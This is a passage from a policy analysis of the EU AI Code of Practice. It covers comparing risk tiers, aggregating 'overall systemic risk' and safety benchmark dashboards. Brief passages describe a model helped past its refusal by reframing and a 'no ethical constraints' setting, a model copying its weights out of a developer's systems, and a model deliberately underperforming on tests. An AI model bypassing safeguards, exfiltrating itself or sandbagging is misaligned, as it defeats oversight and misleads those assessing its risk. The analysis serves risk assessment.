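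## Whether tiers for different risks can be compared

Each company has built its own scale of tiers for each risk, and the published tiers for the four specified risks have little in common. The Code's glossary seems to imply a common scale, because it defines a risk tier as one that "corresponds to a certain level of systemic risk".

| Risk | What the published tiers mainly measure | Evidence | Highest tier reported as reached | What followed |
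|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | How much a model helps novices with known weapons, or experts with new ones | One randomised trial with novices, too small to detect a moderate effect; mostly expert judgement for the higher tier | The lower of two, at Anthropic and OpenAI, at first as a precaution | Release with filters and other safeguards |
| Cyber offence | Which attacks a model can carry out, and how much human help it needs | Strong: working attacks on real software | The highest, Critical, at OpenAI | Release, with the most advanced functions for approved users only |
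| Loss of control | How much a model speeds up AI research | Weak, because rare misbehaviour is hard to measure | None clearly reported | No decision tied to a tier; OpenAI shelved one model over its behaviour |
| Harmful manipulation | How far a model can change beliefs and behaviour, where a tier exists at all | Good for single conversations, weak for whole populations | None clearly reported | No decision tied to a tier; OpenAI favours monitoring after release |

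A high tier does not always lead to a strict decision. OpenAI released a model at its highest tier for cyber risk but shelved another whose problem matched none of its published tiers.

Comparing tiers raises two separate questions. The first is whether a single provider is equally strict about different risks, for example whether OpenAI treats biology as cautiously as hacking. The second is whether two providers' tiers for the same risk match, for example whether Anthropic's CB-1 starts at the same point as OpenAI's High.

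### One provider, several risks

Suppose *p* is the yearly probability of serious harm with safeguards in place, and *D* is the damage. For each risk, a provider has a maximum *p* × *D* that it would accept, even if it has never written it down. The provider is equally strict about two risks if their limits are equal. The large companies do not publish these limits, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs.

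Shared labels are weak evidence that tiers for different risks are comparable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses High and Critical for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and applies the same definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) to all three. This gives the tiers a common minimum level of harm, but two risks could carry the same label even if one were just above that minimum and the other a hundred times higher.

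METR's template comes closer to a common unit because it uses task length for several risks, including cyber offence and sabotage. This makes abilities easier to compare, but it does not make the harms comparable, since eight hours of skilled work on a power station's software could do far more damage than eight hours on something else.

A Signatory may also have good reasons to be less strict about one risk than another. For example, it might accept more residual risk from cyber capabilities than from biological ones because cyber capabilities also help defenders. Measure 4.1 requires Signatories to justify their criteria for each risk, but not to explain why they tolerate more of one risk than of another.

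Signatories still have to compare risks to some extent. They recognise, in a recital that Zacherl reproduces, that the degree of scrutiny should be proportionate to the systemic risks. A company with a limited number of testers therefore needs some idea of which risks are greater.

Choosing a level of protection against theft is easier because the company does not have to rank the harms. Someone who steals a model's parameters gets its abilities in biology, hacking and persuasion all at once, so the company can find the risk that needs the strongest protection and apply that level to the whole model.

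### Two providers, one risk

Comparing providers on a single risk should be easier, because the harm is roughly the same, although similar wording can describe different tests. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, measure uplift against different baselines. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It adds that most evaluations cover a model's standard release, and that special arrangements, such as access programmes for trusted users, are covered less consistently. Two companies could therefore report the same tier for their public models while one of them also offers a much less restricted version to selected laboratories.

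The AI Office could check whether two tiers match by putting the same models through both companies' procedures. Suppose company A's procedure placed six of ten models in the upper tier and company B's placed three. If B's three were all among A's six, the tiers would probably measure the same ability, with B's starting at a higher level. If two of B's three were not among A's six, the tiers would measure different things, and it would make little sense to call either one stricter.

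Ten models would be expensive to test, but even two or three near the threshold would be informative.

### What the Code makes uniform

The Code standardises the form of the assessment much more than its content.

| Element | What every Signatory must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Define them by capabilities, make them measurable, and include one that the model has not reached | How many there are, what they are called and how much harm each represents |
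| Risk estimate | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to use words, a matrix or figures, and whether to use the same format for every risk |
| Safety margin | Allow for errors and changes in the risk's sources, the assessment and the safeguards | How large it is and how to calculate it |
| Justification | Explain why the criteria keep the risk acceptable | What counts as acceptable |
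| Forecast | Estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier reached so far | Whether to give a time range or probabilities, and whether to use other providers' estimates |

The AI Office can expect to find the same elements in every Framework, so it can easily notice a missing margin or forecast. But the Code allows one Signatory to use two tiers called "moderate" and "severe" and another to use five numbered tiers, and it has no table for converting one scale into the other.

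The Code's rules on serious incidents order harms by how soon a Signatory must report them. Under Measure 9.3, a Signatory generally has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. These deadlines probably reflect how quickly the authorities need to act, because a cybersecurity breach can spread to other networks within days. They do not rank the harms by severity, since such a breach is not generally worse than a death.

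### Two risks with the same label

One of the Code's sample formats for a risk estimate multiplies a range of percentages by a range of damages in euros. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Signatory uses single figures for two risks:

- **Biological attack:** a 0.01% chance a year of €100 billion in damage, which gives an expected loss of €10 million a year.
- **Cyber-attack:** a 10% chance a year of €1 billion in damage, which gives an expected loss of €100 million a year.

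The Signatory could label both risks "high", the first because the damage would be enormous and the second because the attack is fairly likely. The label would hide a tenfold difference in expected loss and the fact that the biological attack, if it happened, would be a hundred times as damaging.

The figures are more informative than the label, but they do not show which risk is worse. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such cyber-attack would be about 88%, and the chance of a biological attack about 0.2%. A government could budget for the cyber-attacks as a regular cost, but not for the biological attack, because a €100 billion loss might overwhelm hospitals and public finances in a way that a hundred separate losses of €1 billion would not.

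One way to reflect this is to give large losses extra weight by calculating *p* × *D*^*k*, where *k* is greater than 1. With *D* in billions of euros, the biological risk comes to 0.0001 × 100^*k* and the cyber risk to 0.1. The two are equal when *k* is 1.5, and the biological risk is worse only if *k* is higher. Choosing *k* is a value judgement that the Code leaves to the Signatory.

Uncertainty makes the comparison harder still. If the probability of the biological attack is between 0.001% and 0.1%, its expected loss is between €1 million and €100 million. If the probability of the cyber-attack is between 5% and 20%, its expected loss is between €50 million and €200 million. The ranges overlap, so even a Signatory that cared only about expected losses could not be sure which was larger.

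### What a figure in euros leaves out

The €100 billion in the example already depends on a judgement about the value of life. If a Signatory valued each death at €5 million, another invented figure, 20,000 deaths would account for the whole sum. At €2.5 million per death, the same attack would cost €50 billion. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether it represents deaths, lost production or both.

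Manipulation is harder to express in money. If someone used a model to mislead a million voters, repeating the election might cost a few hundred million euros, but that is a poor measure of the harm. Voters would have lost a fair choice even if the result stayed the same, and a new election might not restore their trust. A company that reported only financial damage would probably rank manipulation below a medium-sized cyber-attack because of the unit it had chosen.

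Irreversible harm causes a different problem, because a single sum has to cover damage with no clear end. A company can usually repair a damaged computer network, while a new disease or a model that has copied itself across the internet might cause harm for decades. Economists usually give future losses less weight than present ones by applying a yearly discount rate. If the damage is €1 billion a year without end, the total is about €33 billion at a rate of 3% (1/0.03), €100 billion at 1%, and unlimited with no discount. The choice of rate can therefore affect the estimate more than anything the Signatory learned from testing the model.

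Measuring harm in money also leaves out the loss of options. If people permanently lost control over important decisions, they might no longer be able to study what went wrong and choose differently, as a society can after a reversible mistake. The Code lists irreversibility among the characteristics that help a risk qualify as systemic, but Measure 3.4 does not require the estimate to show it separately.

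A Signatory could instead report several measures for each risk, such as deaths, financial damage, the number of people whose rights are affected, and how long recovery would take. If one risk was at least as probable as another and at least as bad on every measure, it would be the greater risk. Otherwise, the Signatory would have to explain which measure mattered more. Some risks would remain unranked, but the AI Office could see the value judgements.

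### Forecasts across companies

The Code lets each Signatory design its own tiers, but its rules on forecasting create some pressure towards shared ones. Measure 1.1 allows a Signatory to draw on forecasts and surveys produced with other providers to estimate when it will reach the next tier, as long as it explains the assumptions and uncertainties. The METR (2025) template has a separate section for these estimates.

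The Signatory Taskforce discussed such forecasts at its third meeting, in March 2026. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered combining companies' estimates into an industry view. A combined forecast could be valuable because one company's forecast depends heavily on its own research plans, while an industry forecast could give the AI Office and other authorities warning that a capability was about to become common.

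But an average of forecasts is useful only if the companies are forecasting the same event. Suppose one company's next tier starts at tasks that take a person eight hours, another's starts at 40 hours, and both companies expect the length of task their models can complete to double every four months. Going from eight to 40 hours takes log₂(5), or about 2.3, doublings, so the second company's date will be about nine months later. Their forecasts will seem to conflict even though the companies agree about the pace of progress.

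An average could even move in the wrong direction. Suppose company A expects to pass its next tier in three months and company B in 12, which gives an average of 7.5 months. Three months later, A has passed its tier and expects to reach the following one in 18 months, and B is nine months from its own. The average has risen to 13.5 months. A reader might conclude that the danger is now more distant, although A's models have just become more dangerous.

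To avoid this, companies could keep their own tiers but also forecast a few shared reference points, such as the first model to complete a particular set of eight-hour cyber challenges half the time. Each company would then state where its tiers lie relative to these points. The AI Office could combine the forecasts without imposing the same safeguards or the same level of acceptable risk on every company.

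Fully shared tiers would make comparison easier, but if every company relied on the same tests and those tests missed a dangerous ability, every company would miss it. Developers would also have a stronger incentive to train their models to do well on those tests. Shared reference points would have these problems to a lesser degree, because each company would still use its own tests to decide whether a risk was acceptable.

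### Attempts at a common measure

Signatories recognise in a recital to the Code that sharing test methods and infrastructure has advantages. Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that anyone can run, could serve as a common measure, but researchers designed most popular benchmarks for other purposes.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of risk. The researchers chose five widely used benchmarks from the documentation of five large developers and added a newer one written by experts, for a total of 194,955 questions. They used a language model to sort the questions into the Code's categories and checked its labels against those that human experts had given to a sample of 597 questions.

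On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned the tendency to perform unreliably. No question tested the ability to evade human oversight, to self-replicate or to develop AI autonomously, all of which matter for loss of control.

The study shows that a company cannot assess the four specified risks with these benchmarks alone, but companies may test the other abilities in other ways. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding benchmarks and did not cover SecureBio, a specialised biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic had used. They classified the questions by subject and did not measure any model's risk. Since then, companies have published more specialised tests, such as the cyber tests described earlier.

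In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposed combining capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do, with safety benchmarks, which measure whether it produces harmful output or behaves dangerously. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but it gives the author's opinion, not the Commission's. The study concerns which models should count as having systemic risk and draws on the Code's third draft, so it does not offer a way to decide whether a Signatory's risks are acceptable.

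Under this "dual-trigger" proposal, every general-purpose model would first go through fairly cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. More expensive tests for particular risks would follow for models that scored high, raised concerns, or were meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis. Vanschoren calls these two stages of testing "tiers", but they are not levels of risk.

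The study does not fully settle how the triggers would combine. It recommends classifying models based on high capability together with harmful tendencies, but it also proposes using safety benchmarks to identify dangerous models that are not among the most capable. The second proposal is harder to reconcile with the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities.

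Vanschoren is cautious about putting all four risks on one scale. Cyber benchmarks were quite mature in 2025, but those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI tried to persuade another AI to send it money, which is very different from influencing an electorate. Vanschoren concludes that "a simple numerical score will not suffice" for a complete picture of risk, and recommends common test procedures, an expert group to keep the benchmarks current, and updates about every six months.

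### A public dashboard for the four risks

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and tested 18 models. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means safer. Vanschoren had warned against relying on this kind of score.

The researchers tested the original version of each item, but left those results out of the final score because public questions may have been in the models' training data. They then changed the wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they placed the request in an invented workplace with background documents and pressure to complete the task. Fixed rules or two AI models graded the responses.

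In one example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to create an AI system for propaganda against feminist movements, but helped when the request appeared to come from a consultant working for a government. In the invented setting, the model was also told that it worked without ethical constraints, so the two requests differed in more than context. Other models were safer in the workplace scenarios than with reworded questions. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored 90.7 in the scenarios and 85.0 on the reworded questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro was less safe in the scenarios, scoring 51.5 compared with 69.0 on the reworded questions.

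The table shows six companies' scores. The scores match the dashboard's "worst-case" setting, which counts only a model's least safe response to each item.

| Company | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| OpenAI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 |
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |
| Z.ai (China) | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 |
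| Google | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 |
| Mistral AI | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 |

These results do not assess the companies' most dangerous models. Anthropic's score comes from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's does not include GPT-6 Astra, the model that reached Critical. The dashboard is most useful for comparing how models respond to the same harmful requests, because anyone can see and repeat the tests.

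The low scores for manipulation may reflect problems with the test as well as weaknesses in the models. A human reviewer compared 96 changed requests with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, the share was 16 of 24, or 67% (95% interval about 47% to 82%). The AI graders also agreed less closely with people on manipulation than on the other risks.

Emmerson and colleagues state that the dashboard is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. They asked 21 people to try it. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. A public score could therefore mislead people even when its limitations are displayed beside it.

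### Whether equal scores mean equal risk

Benchmark scores do not reliably show how two models compare in risk, even when both take the same test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, warns that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). The dashboard contains several examples that show why.

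Models with similar average scores can have very different worst-case scores. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 73.7 and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.4, but their worst-case scores were 53.3 and 35.8. Someone who can rephrase a request several times would therefore find the Meta model much easier to misuse.

Worst-case scores depend on how many attempts the testers make. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, each response either passes or fails, and failures are independent. Its average score is 90. With five attempts at each item, it answers safely every time on 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the items, so its worst-case score is 59. The same model could therefore get very different scores on two dashboards simply because one used more attempts per item.

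A safety score, like xAI's ceiling on answers to restricted questions, does not measure how useful a harmful answer would be. The dashboard lets users account for this with the formula *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's general capability and *w* is the weight the user gives to capability.

Suppose model A has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 50, while model B has 65 and 20. If *w*, the weight on capability, is 0, only behaviour counts and A looks safer, by 80 to 65. If *w* is 0.5, B looks safer, by about 72 to 63. The order changes when *w* is about 0.31. Users can choose the weight, which is more honest than hiding it, but a provider using such a formula as an acceptance criterion would have to justify one value. General capability is also a rough substitute for the specific skills that matter, since a model can be good at programming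 and poor at biology.

The way a company releases its model matters too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same average scores, 83.5 and 83.7, and their worst-case scores were within a point of each other. But anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and try to remove its safeguards, while OpenAI can monitor and block Sol's users. Sol, however, is the more capable model, and the scores do not show which difference matters more.

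The scores also leave out how many dangerous requests each model receives. A provider could fill this gap with data on actual use. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), such data can feed into several steps of the risk assessment.

Scores for different risks are even harder to compare. Anthropic's score of 85.7 for CBRN and 59.8 for manipulation could mean that its models handle CBRN requests more safely, or that the manipulation test is harder. The lower score also may not mean the greater danger, because one useful answer about a pathogen could contribute to thousands of deaths, while one misleading political message might change nobody's mind. To compare the two risks, Anthropic would have to estimate how much harm each kind of failure would probably cause, which the benchmarks do not measure.

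## What the Code means by overall systemic risk

Under Measure 4.1, a Signatory must determine whether each systemic risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, even if it cannot rank its risks. The phrase "overall systemic risk" occurs three times in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, always in Measure 4.1. The glossary has entries for risk tiers and acceptance criteria but none for overall systemic risk, and the chapter contains no method for assessing it.

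The drafting history is of little help in interpreting "overall systemic risk". In the European Commission's third draft, the commitment on acceptance refers only to "the systemic risks" that stem from a model. The final commitment is worded similarly, and the phrase appears only in the more detailed measure beneath it, so the draft commitment does not show when the drafters introduced it.

The AI Act doesn't settle the meaning either. Article 55(1) refers to "possible systemic risks", in the plural, and doesn't expressly require providers to judge them as a whole, whereas the Code does.

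### What the phrase could mean

On the narrowest reading, the overall systemic risk is acceptable whenever each individual systemic risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 gives this reading some support, because it requires criteria only for individual risks. The Signatory applies these criteria to each risk and uses the results to judge whether the individual risks and the overall risk are acceptable.

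But if passing every individual test were always enough, the extra words would have no effect, and lawyers usually avoid reading a text that way. The phrase can still have an effect here, because the Signatory must justify in its Framework why its criteria ensure that the overall risk is acceptable, which means explaining why risks that are tolerable individually are also tolerable together. To do so, it might need stricter individual limits, or a check for events such as the Hugging Face intrusion that two separate assessments could both miss.

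Judging risks only one by one also makes the result depend on how the Signatory divides them. For example, under a limit of 1% a year, a single cyber risk of 2% fails, but the same risk listed as two risks of 1% each passes.

"Overall" could also mean that the Signatory adds the risks together and holds the total to a limit. This fits the ordinary meaning of the word, and METR's template uses the term "aggregate risk". But a sum needs a common unit, and Measure 3.4 allows a Signatory to call one risk "moderate" and express another in percentages and euros. The drafters are unlikely to have required a calculation that the permitted formats can make impossible. A Signatory may choose a total limit, but the Code does not require one. Such a limit would also give companies another reason not to list risks beyond the four specified ones, because each added risk would use up part of the limit.

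The phrase could also require Signatories to judge the risks together, including how they affect each other. Appendix 1.2.2 describes some risks as "compounding or cascading", meaning they can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions. The appendix uses this characteristic to help identify risks, but Measure 4.1 requires the acceptance decision to take into account information from risk identification, so a Signatory that has found one risk likely to trigger another must consider this when it decides.

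This reading fits the text best because it gives the phrase a purpose without assuming a common unit for the risks. It also fits the recital that calls for interpreting the chapter in light of its aim to assess and mitigate systemic risks. In practice, however, a company's claim to have considered the risks as a whole is hard to disprove.

The glossary partly clarifies what the Signatory must judge as a whole. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that "in aggregate" make up the model's systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A company that offers a cautious public version and a less restricted one for approved users must consider both.

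It is also unclear whether a model that passes every individual test but fails on overall risk may go on the market. Measure 4.2 allows a Signatory to proceed if "the systemic risks" are acceptable and does not mention overall risk. However, it refers back to Measure 4.1, where judging the overall risk is part of determining whether those risks are acceptable. A finding that the overall risk is unacceptable should therefore stop the release, since otherwise there would be little point in judging it.

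### Four risks that each pass

Suppose a hypothetical model poses four risks, each with a 1% chance a year of causing €10 billion in damage. The Signatory's limit for each risk is 1%, so the model passes all four tests. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the harms occurs in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.94%. The figure changes if the risks are related.

| How the four risks are related | Chance of at least one harm in a year | Chance of all four in the same year | Expected damage a year |
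|---|---|---|---|
| They never occur in the same year | 4% | None | €400 million |
| They are independent | 3.94% | 1 in 100 million | €400 million |
| They always occur together | 1% | 1% | €400 million |

A Signatory that accepted at most a 2% chance of any harm would reject this model in the first two cases and accept it in the last. Yet the last case may well be the worst, because it carries a 1% chance of losing €40 billion in a single year. The Signatory could not tell the cases apart by expected damage either, since it is the same in every row.

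The Signatory could avoid a conflict between its individual limits and its total limit by deriving the individual limits from the total. If each of the four limits is 0.5%, the chance of at least one harm cannot exceed 2%, however the risks are related. This would be a good justification for judging the risks one by one. The Signatory would have to lower the limits whenever it added a risk. With five risks, each limit would be 0.4%.

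### When one risk triggers another

Some scenarios in METR's template involve more than one of the four risks. In one, a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems, and outsiders or the model itself can then run it without safeguards. In another, a model helps malicious actors train other models for weapons development, cyber-attacks or persuasion.

Suppose that the four risks in the example are the four specified ones, and that a loss of control has a 50% chance of leading to a cyber-attack. The chance of a cyber-attack then rises from 1%, the chance that people carry one out, to about 1.5%, and the chance of both harms in the same year is about 0.5%. Suppose also that the two harms together cause €30 billion more damage than they would separately, because the company cannot shut down the model carrying out the attack.

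Expected damage then rises from €400 million to about €600 million a year. The chance of at least one harm stays at 3.94%, because the extra attacks happen only when people have already lost control. A limit on that chance would therefore not account for the damage the cascade adds.

A cyber assessment would reveal part of the problem, since 1.5% is above the 1% limit, but only if it included attacks that begin with a loss of control. Separate assessments could easily leave out the additional €30 billion, because it comes from the combination.

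Risks can also rise together because they have a common cause. If the same filter blocks dangerous requests about biology, hacking and propaganda, a method for getting past it makes harm in all three areas more likely.

Errors in risk estimates can also have a common cause. A model that deliberately underperformed in every test would make all four risks look smaller than they are. If the true chance of each harm were 2% instead of 1%, the chance of at least one would be 7.8%, assuming the harms are independent. A Signatory therefore cannot count on an overestimate of one risk to cancel out an underestimate of another.

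### Combining probability and severity

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it does not explain how to combine them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares several ways to do so. The paper covers the Act's rules for AI systems rather than Article 55, but the same definition of risk applies to both.

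The simplest is expected risk, Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*), which multiplies the probability of each possible event *E* by its severity and adds up the results. It can combine any number of risks, but every severity must be measured in the same unit, and an extreme harm can look minor if it is improbable enough.

In a "severity-first" approach, the assessor judges severity first and estimates probability only for harms that are serious enough. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies this approach, along with balancing risks against a system's benefits and the costs of regulation. They point out that the Act bans some practices regardless of how likely the harm is. A Signatory could adapt the approach to overall risk by setting a separate strict limit for each catastrophic harm and adding up only the smaller harms. This would prevent an average from hiding a catastrophic risk, but the Signatory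 would still have to consider whether one harm could trigger another.

Before combining estimates, the Signatory must also define the events in the same way. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 million chance of contributing to serious harm in any one conversation. Over a year with 100 million independent conversations, the chance of at least one such harm is about 63%. The Signatory therefore cannot add an estimate per conversation to an estimate per year.

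Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation makes their risk look smallest. For example, a company could treat a harm that has never happened as having a probability of zero. If it did this for all four risks, the total would also be zero, however dangerous the model was. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. In the worked example, reporting the chance of at least one harm, the expected damage and the chance of several harms at once would make the cascade much harder for a Signatory to hide.

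### Who should decide what is acceptable

A method for combining risks still needs a limit to compare the result with. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that no major AI regulatory framework, including the AI Act, defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. Their criticism also applies to the Code, which leaves the provider to set the limit and carry out the assessment.

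They propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies. The developer would then use statistical tests to show that its system stays below that level. The proposal follows aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour.

The aviation comparison also shows why the number of risks matters. If an aircraft had 100 independent functions, each exactly at that limit, the chance of at least one failing would be about one in 10 million per hour. Setting the limit for one function therefore requires a rough idea of how many functions there are. Likewise, setting a limit for one risk requires a rough idea of how many risks are on the Signatory's list.

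RoMA, the testing method that Levy and Perl describe, is much narrower than the Code's idea of risk. It makes many small random changes to an input, such as an image, and records the confidence score of the system's strongest wrong answer each time. It uses these scores to estimate how often the system would fail. In tests on small neural networks used in aviation, the estimates were within 1% of an exact calculation.

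RoMA covers system failures and excludes deliberate attacks. CBRN risks, cyber offence and harmful manipulation mostly involve people who misuse a model on purpose, and an attacker searches for a request that works rather than making random changes. An authority could still set a limit for these risks, but testing with RoMA would not show whether a model met it.

Their separation of roles is still useful, because how much risk the public should accept is a political question, and technical expertise gives a company no special authority to answer it.

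### What companies have published

In its August 2025 template, METR notes that the Code prescribes no way to judge aggregate risk but does require some process for doing so. It gives three examples of where companies could look:

- *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests limits such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
- *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* describes severe outcomes to avoid, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.
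- A guide from the US standards agency NIST suggests an overall measure for an AI system, for instance by multiplying the impact of a risk by its likelihood.

The first two have the advantage of starting from an outcome. A power cut can result from a criminal's cyber-attack or from an out-of-control AI agent, and a limit on the outcome could cover both. The 10% example would need broader wording to do this, because it covers only damage that a model enables someone else to cause. Even then, a company would have to consider several outcomes together. NIST's multiplication gives a figure for a single risk, which would still have to be combined with others.

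The template lists the evidence a company will consider, including test results, risk modelling and safety margins. It also commits the company not to proceed if its individual or aggregate risks are unacceptable. However, it does not specify when the aggregate risk becomes unacceptable, so a company that copied this part would have a process for assessing that risk but no criterion for accepting it.

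The companies' published findings mainly cover individual risks. Anthropic's findings for Claude Opus 5.5 on weapons, misalignment and the pace of AI development use three different scales, so readers cannot add them up, and they do not show whether one risk would make another worse. OpenAI explained its decision to release GPT-6 Astra mainly by pointing to its cyber safeguards. The unpublished Frameworks and Model Reports may contain more on overall risk.

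### Whether the AI Office should prescribe a method

Poor data is a good reason not to prescribe a method, because a compulsory formula would make the result look more precise than the evidence allows. Suppose each of four independent risks has a yearly probability somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. The chance of at least one harm then lies between 0.4% and 34%, so the company could not tell whether it met a limit of 2%.

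The harms also differ greatly from one another. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, considered effects on fundamental rights impossible to quantify, at least in money. And methods are still developing. Signatories recognise in a recital that providers who achieve equal or better safety more efficiently should receive credit for it, which would be difficult if everyone had to use a formula fixed in 2025.

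Without guidance, though, the duty is almost impossible to check. Two companies could have identical models and estimate each risk at 1%. One might hold its model back because the total risk is too high, while the other might release it because each risk is acceptable on its own, and both could claim to have followed the Code.

It would be better for the AI Office to issue guidance on the reasoning than to set a fixed limit. The Office could expect each Signatory to choose a method in advance, explain how its risks are related and state what would make the overall risk unacceptable. This would not require amending the Code, because Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the AI Act.

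The AI Office can also ask about individual cases now. It receives the full Frameworks, which must already describe and justify how the company judges overall risk. The Model Report is less certain to help, because Measure 7.2 requires reasons why "the systemic risks" are acceptable and does not mention the whole. But the AI Office can also request the records of key decisions that Signatories keep under Measure 10.1. It could ask a company:

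- whether its estimates for different risks cover the same period and the same kind of event;
- which risks depend on the same safeguard, and what would happen to each if that safeguard failed;
- which scenarios involve one risk triggering another, and where the company counted the additional harm;
- what combination of results would have led it to reject a model that passed every individual test.

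The AI Office can also look beyond a single company. If ten companies each released a model like the one in the worked example, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one harm in a year would be about 33%. None of the ten assessments would show this, because each covers only one model.

The answers to these questions would show whether a company had judged overall risk separately from the individual tests. If it could not name any combination of results that would have changed its decision, its verdict on overall risk would add nothing to those tests. The questions would not allow the AI Office to impose a limit of 2% or any other figure.
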